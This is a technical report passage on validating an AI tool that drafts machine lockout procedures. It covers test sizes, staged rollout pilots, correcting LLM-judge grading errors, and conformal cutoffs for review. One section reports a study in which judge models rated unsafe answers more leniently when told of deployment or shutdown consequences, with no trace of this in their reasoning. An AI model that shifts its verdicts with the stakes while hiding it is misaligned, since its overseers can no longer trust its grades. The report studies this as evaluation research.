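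Comparing two versions can take even more drafts than testing one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate requires about 3,700 cases for each version. A site can reduce expert checking by running both versions on the same machines and having experts check only the drafts in which a critical item differs. This won't reveal errors common to both versions, but the original test's results already include those. If the new version differs on many critical items, the site needs a full test.

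A pass should also have an end date, because some changes go unnoticed. A supplier may update its model without telling customers, or a plant may replace a valve without updating the drawing. A year is a reasonable maximum for lockout procedures, since an employee must already inspect how each one is used at least once a year. If the supplier won't keep a model version fixed or announce changes, the site should run a small test every week.

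### Loosening checks in stages

A site can start using a tool before all the evidence is in if people check everything at first. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot, begun by Nolla Health in October 2026, in which an AI system prescribes skin treatments for mild to moderate acne. Physicians check the prescriptions in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). For roughly the next 500, physicians review prescriptions the AI has already issued. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes this second stage as covering the first 500 prescriptions, followed by reviews of a sample.

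If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 3%. After 600 cases without one, it is 0.5%. That may be low enough for an acne cream, but it is far too high for an error like a missing ram block. The company's chief medical adviser also told KSL that more than 10,000 cases were tested beforehand, but we can't calculate a bound from that figure without the number of errors.

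In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. To move on to each next stage, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, followed by monthly random samples. These thresholds apply to the observed agreement rate, so nine disagreements in 1,000 would pass even though the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require four or fewer disagreements. The agreement rate also counts trivial and dangerous differences equally.

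Utah's stages depend on the number of cases reviewed, so checks don't loosen merely because time has passed. A pilot with the company Doctronic, which renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, was still in its first stage after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a practitioner still had to authorise every request, so that result doesn't show what the AI would do alone.

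Lockout needs stricter stages than acne because reviewing a procedure after its release would leave workers relying on it under the press while the reviewer looked for mistakes. At every stage, the site should check each procedure's critical items at the machine before workers use the procedure. The site can relax the second reading of the whole text or the full check of administrative items, but only when the upper bound for those errors is below its limit. It should decide this separately for each type of press.

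Later samples also need to be large enough to detect a problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for monthly reviews of 5% to 10% of renewals in the final stage. If 12 of 400 press drafts had a critical error, a 5% sample (20 drafts) would include at least one of the 12 less than half the time.

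### When to stop

The Doctronic pilot also shows why a site should agree on stopping rules in advance. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could remain on outdated treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards, including automatic referral of complex cases to a physician. The draft agreement lets the state or the company end the pilot at any time, but it lists performance measures without numerical targets, so the two sides had no agreed result for deciding whether to continue.

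For the press, the number of critical errors that should end a release depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.1%, a tool exactly at the limit has a 33% chance of making at least one critical error in 400 drafts, and a 6% chance of making two or more. One error would call for an investigation, and a second should be enough to withdraw the pass. With a limit of 0.0067%, a tool at the limit has less than a 3% chance of making even one, so the first should be enough to withdraw the pass. These counts must include errors that reviewers corrected, because the test measured the drafts before correction.

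Any critical error should also trigger an immediate hold on drafts for that type of press, even if the tool's passing result still stands. The site should then search every procedure already in use for the same error and check the affected machines. Technicians need the authority to start this hold without waiting for a manager who wants the drafts finished.

Once the developers correct the fault, they have a new version of the tool, and its count of clean drafts starts from zero. Suppose the first critical error appears in draft 2,000 of a 2,995-draft test. Fixing the prompt and checking the remaining 995 drafts would not complete the test, because the new version would have only 995 clean drafts and an upper bound of 0.3%.

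## What if the automated grader is wrong?

Few sites can pay experts to read thousands of test drafts, so an automated grader usually does most of the marking. The grader is often a second language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. The test sizes above are correct only if the marking is free of errors.

A grader can pass a draft that lacks a critical item or fail a sound one. Its detection rate is the share of drafts with a critical error that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts it flags.

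Suppose the tool's true critical-miss rate is 1%, and the grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% (all figures for the press are again illustrative). Of 10,000 drafts, 100 have a critical error and 9,900 have none. The grader correctly flags 90 drafts and wrongly flags 495, so it reports a critical-miss rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true figure. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags when nearly all drafts are free of critical errors.

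A site that sees a reported error rate of 5.85% may reject a tool that meets its limit. The site may instead make the grader less strict, which can hide real errors. If the false alarms disappear but the grader now detects only half the critical errors, the reported rate is 0.5%, when the true rate is 1%.

### Correcting the reported rate

The reported rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

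reported rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the press, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen (1978) introduced this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* to estimate how common a disease is. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which drafts are faulty. The 585 flagged drafts include 495 sound ones, and the 9,415 that passed include 10 faulty ones.

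The site also has to measure the grader's error rates by having experts grade some of the same drafts. If the grader flags 5 of 100 sound drafts, its true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 6%. At 3%, the 585 flags would imply a critical-miss rate of 3.3%. At 6%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. A simplified version of their formula for the upper bound is:

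upper bound ≈ c + 1.645 × √[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − c)² × F(1 − F)/s + c² × D(1 − D)/k] ÷ (D − F)

Here c is the corrected rate and R the reported rate in n drafts. F is the false-alarm rate among s sound drafts, and D is the detection rate among k faulty ones. With 10,000 automatically graded drafts and 100 faulty drafts for measuring detection, the bounds are:

| Sound drafts used to measure false alarms (illustrative) | Corrected rate | Approximate 95% upper bound |
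|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.6% |
| Error rates known exactly | 1% | 1.5% |

False alarms cause nearly all the uncertainty about the grader. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the experts' work, this site should use about 11 sound drafts for every faulty one.

The second row takes 1,100 expert grades. If experts instead graded 1,000 randomly chosen drafts and found 10 with a critical error, the upper bound would be 1.7%, so the site would learn more without the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 1%, automated grading gives a more precise estimate than human grading only if the grader is right about 99% of the time on both faulty and sound drafts, even if it can grade an unlimited number. They tested seven automated judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better.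 None was accurate enough to beat human grading, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction can fail when the human-graded sample is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of film recommendations had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected results were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A site that does the same shouldn't treat a corrected rate of zero as proof that no draft is dangerous.

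A weak grader also makes safe and unsafe tools look alike. With the detection rate (36.9%) and false-alarm rate (6.2%) of the best single-prompt judge that Fox and colleagues tested, a drafting tool with a true critical-miss rate of 1% would have a reported rate of 6.5%, and a tool with a true rate of 3% would have a reported rate of 7.1%.

### Reusing a correction for a new version

A site that has measured its grader's error rates can be badly misled if it reuses them after the drafting tool changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval excluded the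 true difference. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error.

The same thing can happen with the press. Suppose a new version of the tool has a critical-miss rate of 2%, twice the old rate, but writes in a style closer to the reference procedures, so the grader's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 4%. The reported rate is 5.72%. Correcting it with the grader's old error rates gives 0.85%, so the more dangerous version appears to be an improvement.

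Fiedler gets better results from PPI++, which starts with a human-graded sample from the version being tested and adjusts it using the automated grades, giving little weight to a poor grader. For a 1% critical-miss rate and the grader in the press example, even unlimited automated grades would add only about as much precision as having experts grade 15% more drafts. Lee and colleagues warn that a simpler version of the method becomes biased if the share of faulty drafts in the human-graded sample differs from the share in the full test. The sample therefore has to be random, without extra faulty drafts added to measure detection.

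### A gate for the grader

A site can require the grader to agree with experts before using it, instead of correcting the results. The simplest measure, the percentage of matching verdicts, is misleading when errors are rare. If 1% of drafts have a critical error, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

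*Beyond Omission* (Roy, November 2026) set a stricter standard for passing. It tested whether language models leave out critical information more often in Bengali than in English. Roy prepared 157 tasks, each in English, in Bengali, and in Bengali mixed with English terms. One task asked what to do when a computer's files suddenly can't be opened. GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B gave 1,413 responses in total. The rubrics, fixed before any model ran, listed 743 required items, 348 of them critical. Each task also had a safety check that failed any response with a serious false claim.

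Before GPT-5.4 graded the responses, it had to match human reviewers on specially written test answers, within three limits set in advance.

| Agreement with reviewers | Limit | First attempt | Revised instructions, new answers | After re-rating | Sample of real responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All required items (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.80 | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.843 |
| Critical items | 90% | 97 of 98 | 182 of 183 | 183 of 183 | 137 of 140 |
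| Safety checks | 100% | 25 of 30 | 95 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 56 of 60 |

After the first failure, a reviewer examined seven disputed judgements and upheld the human score each time. Roy traced the disagreements to gaps in the grader's instructions, which didn't define, for example, how serious a false claim had to be. The grader had also treated missing safeguards as unsafe advice. Roy rewrote the instructions, left the limits unchanged and tested the grader on 88 new answers. The grader missed the safety limit again, with 95 of 99.

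The reviewer then re-rated the eight answers where the human and grader had disagreed, mixed with 12 where they had agreed, without knowing which were which. Six of the eight disputed scores changed, all towards the grader's. All 62 scores on the other 12 answers stayed the same. With the revised human scores, the grader met every limit, and Roy used it for the full study. When a reviewer later rated 60 of the real responses, agreement was too low on the safety checks (93%) and on required items in Bengali (an alpha of 0.77).

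The study found almost no difference in omissions, with the rate for critical items 0.3 percentage points higher in Bengali (confidence interval −1.4 to +1.5). But Bengali responses scored 5 points lower on critical items and were 9.3 percentage points less likely to meet every requirement. Both gaps came from Qwen and Gemma. Qwen failed to cover 67 critical items fully in Bengali, but it omitted only six of them. The rest were wrong, vague or partly covered. A grader that checks only whether a step is present would miss most such faults.

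The result that matters for setting a similar gate is 95 of 99, which Roy reports as the untouched one. As FDA guidance on diagnostic tests explains, re-checking only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it, and even settling each one with a coin flip would raise it. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, this practice raises agreement between two tests from 95.9% to 99.5%, although both are wrong about seven patients on whom they agree. The FDA recommends re-checking some of the agreed cases too. Roy partly follows this recommendation by including 12 agreed answers, but the same reviewer had scored them the first time, so they test consistency more than correctness.

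Requiring 100% agreement also means little unless the test size is specified. A grader that gets 5% of safety checks wrong still has a 21% chance of getting 30 in a row right. Even an undisputed score of 99 out of 99 leaves an upper bound of 3% on the grader's error rate, and a score of 56 out of 60 leaves an upper bound of about 15%. A site should set a limit on this upper bound instead of requiring 100% agreement, and include real drafts in the test.

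The site also needs to decide beforehand what happens if the grader fails. If the human scores are wrong, the site should correct them and then test the grader on new drafts, with a different expert setting the scores. Roy could repeat the analysis without the safety check, and the gap between the languages widened, so the study's conclusion didn't depend on that check. But a site releasing lockout procedures can't drop the check for dangerous instructions, so if the grader fails that part of the gate, experts have to do the check themselves.

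### Telling the grader what is at stake

A grader's verdicts can also depend on what its prompt says about the consequences of its scores. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four different prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgements. One prompt was neutral. The others each added a consequence: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or deployment to millions of users for high scores.

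Gupta and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-R1's judgement of subtly harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a safety test. The model rated 33.1% of the answers unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment. The paper's tables show a larger drop on general questions, where DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 73.8% to 61.3%. The researchers searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for phrases about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

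The average drop on the two safety tests was only about 3 points. The paper counts 58 of 72 comparisons as more lenient, but that includes cases with no change. Its tables show a drop in 46. On the second safety test, two of the three judges rated more of the subtly harmful answers unsafe when the prompt mentioned deployment. The effect is less consistent than the main example suggests, and nobody has tested it on lockout procedures.

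However, the site can leave the consequences out of the prompt as a free precaution. It should also measure the grader's error rates with exactly the prompt it will use in the real test, because rates measured with a different prompt can make the correction wrong.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the press's accumulator appears only as a small symbol on a drawing, and the drafting model omits the step for releasing its stored energy. A grader with an expert's list of required items can still detect the omission. But if another model compiled the list from the same drawing, the accumulator may be missing there too, and the draft would score 100%. Even with a correct list, the grader might wrongly accept "switch off the pump" as releasing all stored energy. Clegg and colleagues had a similar worry about the York scheme for surgical risks, where their AI adjudicator might not recognise every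 synonym.

The Rogan-Gladen correction for grader error can fail if the grader's detection rate was measured on omissions that are easier to detect than the drafting model's own. Suppose the grader detects 90% of the omissions that experts plant in test drafts, but only 40% of the drafting model's, because both models tend to fail on the same drawings. With a true critical-miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the grader would report a rate of 5.7%, which the correction, using the 90% detection rate, would reduce to 0.82%. The tool would appear to meet a 1% limit even though its true rate is twice that.

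Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is greater between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore not be more independent graders.

Comparing several graders' verdicts can't rule out a shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if the models' errors are consistent with one another, the comparison reveals no contradiction, and error-rate limits calculated from agreement are no longer valid.

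### Ways to check the grader

Planted omissions can be used to measure the grader's detection rate as well as to test reviewers. If the grader catches all 59 planted omissions of the ram block, the site can be 95% confident that the grader detects more than 95% of omissions like those. Testing all five critical items this way takes 295 drafts. Ordinary drafts seldom contain enough errors to measure the detection rate. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) added a set of 72 medical answers, rich in unsafe ones, because its first two sets contained too few unsafe answers to estimate the judge's detection rate.

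The grader should get credit only if it names the missing item. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on medical chatbot answers. When both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the AI judge's was a missing list of medical conditions that make exercise unsafe.

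Planted omissions can also be too easy to catch. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the best general judge scored the flawed note lower in 69% of pairs when the missing fact was completely gone, but in only 53% when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Chance would give 50%. So the experts should also plant omissions that leave a trace. For example, a draft could list safety blocks among the tools but leave out the step for placing them. The experts still can't plant omissions of hazards they don't know about.

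Using a grader from a different model family reduces the risk that the drafter and grader share a flaw, but some flaws are common to many families. When Fox and colleagues replaced their GPT judge with a Gemini one, it also detected omissions much less reliably than added or altered content. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and another type of automated judge, called decision models, made many of the same errors, including when the decision model came from a second vendor. The study could not establish whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unwritten rules.

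Fixed-code matching uses an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program can check that the draft contains the tag number of the hydraulic supply valve and the word "lock" in the same step. It gives the same result every time, and a sentence about deployment can't influence it. But it would accept "do not lock valve HV-2" and reject a correct instruction that calls the valve by another name. The site can prevent many of these errors by making the drafting tool fill in a form with a separate field for each valve and action. The program still can't find a valve that is missing from its list.

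Rule-based graders can work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a word-matching rule was slightly better than the AI judge at recognising real businesses from the review site Yelp. But the judge's worst net error on any catalogue was 7.5 percentage points, while the worst for each of the five alternatives was at least 28.

A random sample graded by experts is the best test of how the grader performs on the tool's real errors. The sample must include drafts that the grader passed, since those contain the errors it missed. But such errors can be too rare to find this way. In the example at the start of this section, 10 of the 9,415 passed drafts had a critical error, and a random sample of 300 of them would have only a 28% chance of including one or more of those 10.

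The experts should grade each draft before they see the automated verdict, because the verdict could influence them. Their reference procedures need checking too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with the consultation transcripts and found a significant discrepancy in every one. For the press, at least some experts should work from the machine itself instead of the drawing that the drafter and grader used.

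## Can a cutoff on each draft decide which drafts need extra review?

If a press has no reference procedure, nobody can calculate a draft's recall, but a program can predict the probability that the draft has no critical errors. It might use an automated grader's verdict, the drafting model's stated confidence, or the agreement between several drafts of the same procedure. The site can set a cutoff for this probability. Drafts below the cutoff get a fuller review, in which, for example, a second technician lists the press's energy sources before reading the draft, and the rest get ordinary review.

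Releasing a draft here means only that it skips the fuller review. Someone still has to check its critical items at the machine, because reviewers who only read the text miss too many errors. All figures for the press are again illustrative.

### The reject option

Researchers call this arrangement a reject option. A model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and a person takes over. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, date the idea to at least 1970, when Chow published a rule for balancing errors against rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as a formula. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the model should answer whenever that probability is above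 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

For drafts, the rule becomes:

release if probability of a critical error < cost of fuller review ÷ loss that fuller review would prevent

Suppose a fuller review costs $200 and a faulty draft causes an average loss of $375,000, as before. If the review prevented the whole loss, the site should release a draft without it only if the draft's probability of a critical error is below 0.053%, or about 1 in 1,900. If the review prevented four-fifths of the loss, the cutoff would be 0.067%. Almost every draft should therefore get the fuller review unless the score can identify drafts with error rates this low. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a similar rule to content moderation and calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay.

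Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't determine the right answer from the information it has, for example when a drawing could show either of two valves. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, for example when a press has a new kind of accumulator. A program can often detect novelty before the model writes anything, so the site could send cases involving unfamiliar presses straight to a technician.

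Chow's rule needs true probabilities, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six models on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their average error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset. Agreement between ten answers to the same question was the best guide to correctness on seven of the eight datasets. But agreement won't reveal an error the drafting model makes every time, such as leaving out the ram block.

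*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that a hand-picked threshold gives no formal guarantee about the error rate among accepted outputs. That includes a cutoff a site chooses by trying several and keeping the one that seems to work.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets the cutoff from examples, without assuming that the scores are probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced the general algorithm. For drafts, it has four steps:

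1. Experts mark a set of n drafts, called the calibration set, for critical errors.
2. The program scores the same drafts without seeing the reference procedures.
3. For each possible cutoff, the site counts the calibration drafts that would be both released and critically wrong.
4. The site chooses the lowest cutoff at which (count + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than its limit.

With 199 calibration drafts and a limit of 2%, (count + 1) ÷ 200 can be at most 0.02, so the count can be at most 3.

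| Cutoff (illustrative) | Calibration drafts released | Released and critically wrong | (Count + 1) ÷ 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 8 | 4.5% |
| 0.70 | 150 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 1 | 1% |

Of these four cutoffs, 0.80 is the lowest that meets the limit. At that cutoff, the site would release about 60% of new drafts and send the rest to fuller review.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next draft is wrong. If that draft is pooled with the 199, there is a lowest cutoff at which no more than 4 of the 200 are both released and wrong. If the new draft is like the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its chance of being released and wrong at that cutoff is at most 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. The site's cutoff, chosen from the 199 drafts, is at least as high, and raising a cutoff never releases more drafts, so the 2% limit applies there too.

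With 199 calibration drafts, the algorithm holds back every draft if the limit is below 0.5%, because the same formula gives (0 + 1) ÷ 200 = 0.5% even when no released calibration draft is wrong. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration drafts, and the earlier limit of 0.0067% needs about 15,000. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard algorithm leaves part of its error allowance unused, and offers a version that uses more of it.

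### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that a new draft has at most a 2% chance of being both released and critically wrong, averaged over all the calibration sets the site might have drawn. The site draws only one set, which may be unrepresentative. For a tool that makes critical errors in 5% of its drafts, a cutoff chosen this way from 199 drafts has about a 44% chance of letting the true rate exceed 2%, and about a 15% chance of letting it exceed 3%. A site that wants 95% confidence in the 2% limit can't accept any errors among the released calibration drafts. It could start at the strictest cutoff and loosen it step by step, keeping the last cutoff before an error appears.

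The average also covers all presses. If the oldest tenth are much harder to write for, 20% of their drafts could be both wrong and released without breaking the 2% limit, as long as the other presses had no such errors. The guarantee also doesn't apply to drafts unlike those in the calibration set. As in the earlier tests, the calibration presses need to be a fair sample and new to the developers.

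The 2% is also a share of all drafts, including those the site holds back. In the table, 3 of the 120 released drafts are wrong, which is 2.5%. If the score were worse at ranking drafts, the lowest permitted cutoff might release only 30 drafts, 3 of them wrong. One released draft in ten would then have a critical error, and the site would still meet its limit. A reviewer who sees only released drafts would care more about the 10% than the 2%.

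### Limiting errors among released drafts

The share of released drafts that are wrong is harder to control. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the number of wrong answers released and the total number released both change with the cutoff. Suppose one cutoff releases 100 drafts, of which 2 are wrong, and a stricter one releases 40, of which 1 is wrong. The stricter cutoff raises the share from 2% to 2.5%. The proof behind conformal risk control doesn't cover this case, because it requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff becomes stricter.

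Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a bound that works for this share. It depends on how stable the cutoff is:

error among released drafts ≤ limit + 2 × (1 − limit) × K ÷ (n + 1)

This form applies to limits below 50%. K is the furthest that removing one draft can move the cutoff in the ranking, averaged over possible calibration sets. With 199 drafts and a 2% limit, the bound is about 3% if K is 1 and about 7% if K is 5. K is usually small when the score ranks drafts well.

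Conformal alignment limits the same share for a whole batch of new drafts. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, first train a program to predict which outputs are acceptable. For each new output, they then compare its score with those of the unacceptable outputs in a separate calibration set:

p = (1 + unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few or no bad outputs scored as well as the new one. The program sorts the p-values of the m new outputs from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most limit × k ÷ m, and releases the k outputs with the smallest p-values. The expected share of bad outputs among those released is then no higher than the limit.

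Suppose the site has 400 new press drafts, 199 calibration drafts and a 2% limit. A draft that scores above every faulty calibration draft has a p-value of 1 ÷ 200, or 0.005. If 150 drafts score this high, the threshold for k = 150 is 0.02 × 150 ÷ 400, or 0.0075, so the site can release all 150. If only 80 do, the threshold is 0.004 and the site can't release them unless a larger group qualifies with a higher p-value. The site also can't use this method with a limit below 0.5%, because no p-value can be smaller than 0.005.

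Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and on AI reports of chest X-rays, and the average share of bad outputs stayed within the limit. When they instead treated a model's confidence in its own trivia answers as a probability, too many wrong answers got through. With a 5% limit, the method released about half of the acceptable trivia answers from one model and almost none from a weaker one. A few hundred reference examples were enough for useful results.

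The X-ray test also shows why the definition of "acceptable" matters. A report counted as acceptable if it matched the radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a report with two wrong findings could still pass. For lockout, the calibration labels should use the veto rule instead.

### Keeping the important content

The same mathematics can control what goes into a text. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use a model to score each sentence of a document for importance and keep those above a cutoff. For each calibration document, they find the highest cutoff that keeps the required share of its important sentences. With 100 calibration documents and a permitted failure rate of 10%, they use the 10th lowest of these cutoffs. At least 90% of new summaries should then keep the required share.

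This control makes the summaries longer. With a target of keeping 80% of the important sentences in 80% of documents, the cutoff based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores removed between 14% and 49% of the text, depending on the dataset. Telling a model how much important content to keep produced shorter summaries, but only 55% to 70% of those for company earnings calls met the target.

The guarantee covers only sentences copied word for word. When Kuwahara and colleagues had a model rewrite the selected sentences into smoother text, it dropped some important content but still did much better than with direct instructions. For the press, the site could use the method to select every important sentence from the manual and check the draft against that list. With 100 calibration documents, the permitted failure rate can't be set below about 1%. The method also can't supply a ram block that the manual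 never mentions.

*CARE*, the system that flags possible omissions in medical summaries, works in a similar way but leaves the summary unchanged. It flags a source sentence that seems both important and missing from the summary. Its developers set the cutoffs for importance and absence together, because adding a second cutoff later can hide omissions that the first one flagged.

With a target of leaving no more than 15% of omissions unflagged, the average share left unflagged on five datasets was between 2.0% and 10.4%. The flags meant extra reading. *CARE* flagged 26% of the source sentences for X-ray reports, but 62% to 72% on the three datasets with the longest documents. In the test with clinicians, the flags and the clinicians together found 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians without flags, and the reviews took no longer.

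A 15% target is far too lenient for the five critical items on the press. The guarantee also applies to omissions as labelled by GPT-5, which agreed with clinicians somewhat less often than they agreed with each other. A site would do better to calibrate on labels from its own experts.

### When the new drafts are different

Some limits are out of reach without holding back many drafts. Kotte gives the minimum for any method that limits errors among released outputs:

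share held back ≥ (overall error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

If 5% of press drafts have a critical error and the limit is 0.1%, the site must hold back at least 4.9% of them. That minimum assumes the score ranks every faulty draft at the bottom, so with a real score the site has to hold back more. On Kotte's datasets, the best of three methods could certify a cutoff in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, mostly because the models' error rates were far above the limits.

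Kotte also applied a cutoff from one dataset to another. In 14 of 16 transfers, errors among released outputs exceeded the 10% limit. The models got 40% to 84% of the new material wrong, so meeting the limit would have required holding back at least a third of it. Adjusting the cutoff as results came in from released outputs failed just as often. A monitor that also used feedback on whether the held-back outputs were right stayed within the limit in all 16 cases. Kotte proves that feedback from released outputs alone can't guarantee the limit if the material can change arbitrarily.

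The site can get both kinds of feedback because people review every draft. It should record each critical error in both held-back and released drafts, including errors that technicians find at the machine. The record will still lack errors that everyone missed. A new type of press needs its own calibration set as well as its own test.

### A pilot on real lockout procedures

In one published pilot, *Learning Audit Burden Indices and Measuring Semantic Drift Metrics*, Roch (2026) worked with the aircraft maker Bombardier and tried to rank 130 real lockout procedures for review. A technician wrote each procedure with a language model's help, edited it and submitted it to a reviewer, who approved it or sent it back. Reviewers returned 45 of the 130 (35%) at least once.

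Roch built an "audit burden index" to predict how much work each procedure would cause. The index is a weighted sum of text features, including the procedure's structure, its wording, and the constraints it describes, such as interactions between energy sources. Roch chose the weights using pairs of procedures that a simple rule had ranked by expected effort, along with three records of the review process: how long approval took, how many revisions there were, and whether the reviewer returned the document.

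| Test on the 20% of procedures held out from training | Index | Older rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked in the expected order | 72% | 64% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) for returned procedures | 0.85 | 0.80 |

An AUC of 0.85 means a returned procedure had a higher index than one approved immediately in 85% of comparisons. The held-out set had only 26 procedures, about nine of them returned if the share was typical, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.80 could easily be due to chance. The expected order of the pairs came from a simple rule instead of expert judgement, so the 72% is weak evidence of accuracy. Removing the constraint features lowered the AUC on the whole set from 0.88 to 0.80, a larger drop than from removing any other feature group.

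The index predicts how much effort a draft will take to review, which can be very different from how dangerous the draft is. A long, correct procedure for a press with four energy sources may take hours to review. A draft that leaves out the accumulator and the ram block is shorter and describes fewer interactions, so it would probably get a lower index. The review records have the same weakness, because when a reviewer misses a fatal omission, the procedure looks like an easy approval. Roch says the index is for monitoring and triage, "not for automated approval". A supervisor could use it to share out the work, but a low index doesn't justify skipping a check.

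*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a ranking closer to what the site needs, based on how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, whether a reviewer could correct it and the resources the review would take. On a public benchmark where reviewers could check 20% of outputs, this ranking and one based on risk alone performed almost equally on exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

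Roch's measures of drift may be more useful for setting cutoffs, because they can show when new drafts no longer resemble the calibration set. A language model turns each procedure into a list of numbers, and the program calculates the distance between the averages for earlier and later procedures. This distance was between 0.08 and 0.11 within the five main equipment families but 0.18 for the whole collection, which suggests that the mix of equipment had changed. Later procedures also tended to be further from the first 20, so a site that had chosen its cutoff from those 20 would have good reason to recalibrate. But these measures are based on the language of the procedures, so they can't detect that someone has replaced a valve without updating the drawing.

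### Repeated checking and regeneration

A program can discard a doubtful draft and ask for another instead of sending the draft to a person. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have several AI checkers vote on each output. If too few approve, the model writes new outputs until one passes.

If bad outputs all have the same chance of approval, and each checker votes independently, extra checkers reduce the failure rate very quickly. Watts and Sokol compared an estimate based on these assumptions with one that allows some bad outputs to be more convincing than others. They used six checkers on two tasks. In one, a model had to keep to the right answer to a maths problem when a user insisted on a wrong one. In the other, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a passcode secret.

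| Failure rate | Maths problem | Passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted if all bad outputs are equally convincing | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted if some are more convincing | 17.2% | 4.2% |
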